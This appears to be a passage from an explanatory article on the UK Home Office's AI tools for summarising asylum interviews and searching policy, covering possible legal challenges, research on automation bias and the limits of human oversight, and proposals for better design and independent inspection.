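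The Home Office could answer a challenge to the summary tool by pointing out that it ran a pilot, removed faulty summaries and later checked a sample. But judges scrutinise asylum decisions especially closely, and the claimant could argue that it was irrational to keep using the tool unchanged after 22% of the sample failed. The policy tool looks more vulnerable to challenge, because the pilot measured users' confidence in it and the testing has stopped.

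The duty to consider equality may offer an easier route to challenge. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to establish whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The Home Office says its equality assessments demonstrate compliance, but according to its own evaluation, the summary pilot was too small to test outcomes for all characteristics.

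### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

The Home Office's position and the exception in Article 22C both rely on a human noticing when the software is wrong. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people do. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events but missed a few. Students without the aid responded correctly to those missed events 97% of the time, compared with only 59% for students with it, although the instruments showed both groups the same information. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, most students followed it.

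The missed alerts resemble omissions from a summary. In both cases the information is available, but people stop looking for it because they expect the machine to flag it. Students in a simulator are not trained officials, though, and an official has more time to check a transcript than a pilot has to check a dial.

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested a task closer to public administration by asking members of the public to predict, with or without a risk score, whether criminal defendants would reoffend or fail to appear in court. People who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone and could not reliably judge the score's accuracy. They also responded to it differently for Black and white defendants.

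Unlike some other experiments, three Dutch studies published in 2023 by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The third study tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the country's childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful. Officials may therefore trust a model's summary no more than a colleague's, but they might not check either one against the transcript.

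Officials sent seven reports about the British summary tool to its feedback inbox in four months, according to Illingworth, who rightly warns that people under-report problems through voluntary channels. But specialists found 45 failures among only 203 summaries, so officials must have either missed most of the faulty summaries or noticed them and reported almost none. If they noticed them, the woman's claim might be safe, but the Home Office would learn little about how to improve the tool.

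In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people generally cannot do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable. They also let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the official at the end of the process. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and show by experiment that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review that evidence before the agency adopts the system.

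Green's criticism applies well to the asylum tools. The Home Office points to the official who signs the decision, but its pilot relied on interviews with officials to find out whether they depended too much on the summaries. None of them thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but they could be sincere and still wrong, as people in the choice-blindness experiments were about their reasons. Green's conclusion is less convincing as a case against all human involvement, because an official who meets the claimant and reads the file can still notice things that are missing from a summary.

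A better design could make that more likely. The lawyers advising Open Rights Group suggest software that labels the transcript instead of writing new text, for example by marking the paragraphs that describe torture. Such an index could also miss the visit to the sister, but it would direct the official to the claimant's own words. Adding page references to the current summaries would help too. The pilot's designers left them out to keep the tool simple, and the Home Office said it could reconsider.

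### Inspection and law reform

The borders inspector reported in June 2026 that the policy tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". The inspector's evidence dates from 2025, before the summary tool's general release. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reported in October that the inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections, but would not confirm whether they would cover AI. The campaigners want both tools suspended and independently audited. The Home Office plans no independent audit and told Illingworth's sources that the tools were "still in early deployment and iteration".

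The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, included automated decision-making by public bodies in the programme of work it announced in September 2025. It could consider whether people should have rights like those in Article 22C when software shapes a decision that an official signs.

An inspector could check for omissions without waiting for a new law, using the same blind sampling that auditors can use to estimate error rates. Experienced officials would mark the important facts in each transcript, then count how many the summary left out. The refusal letters would show how often the deciding official had found the missing facts anyway.
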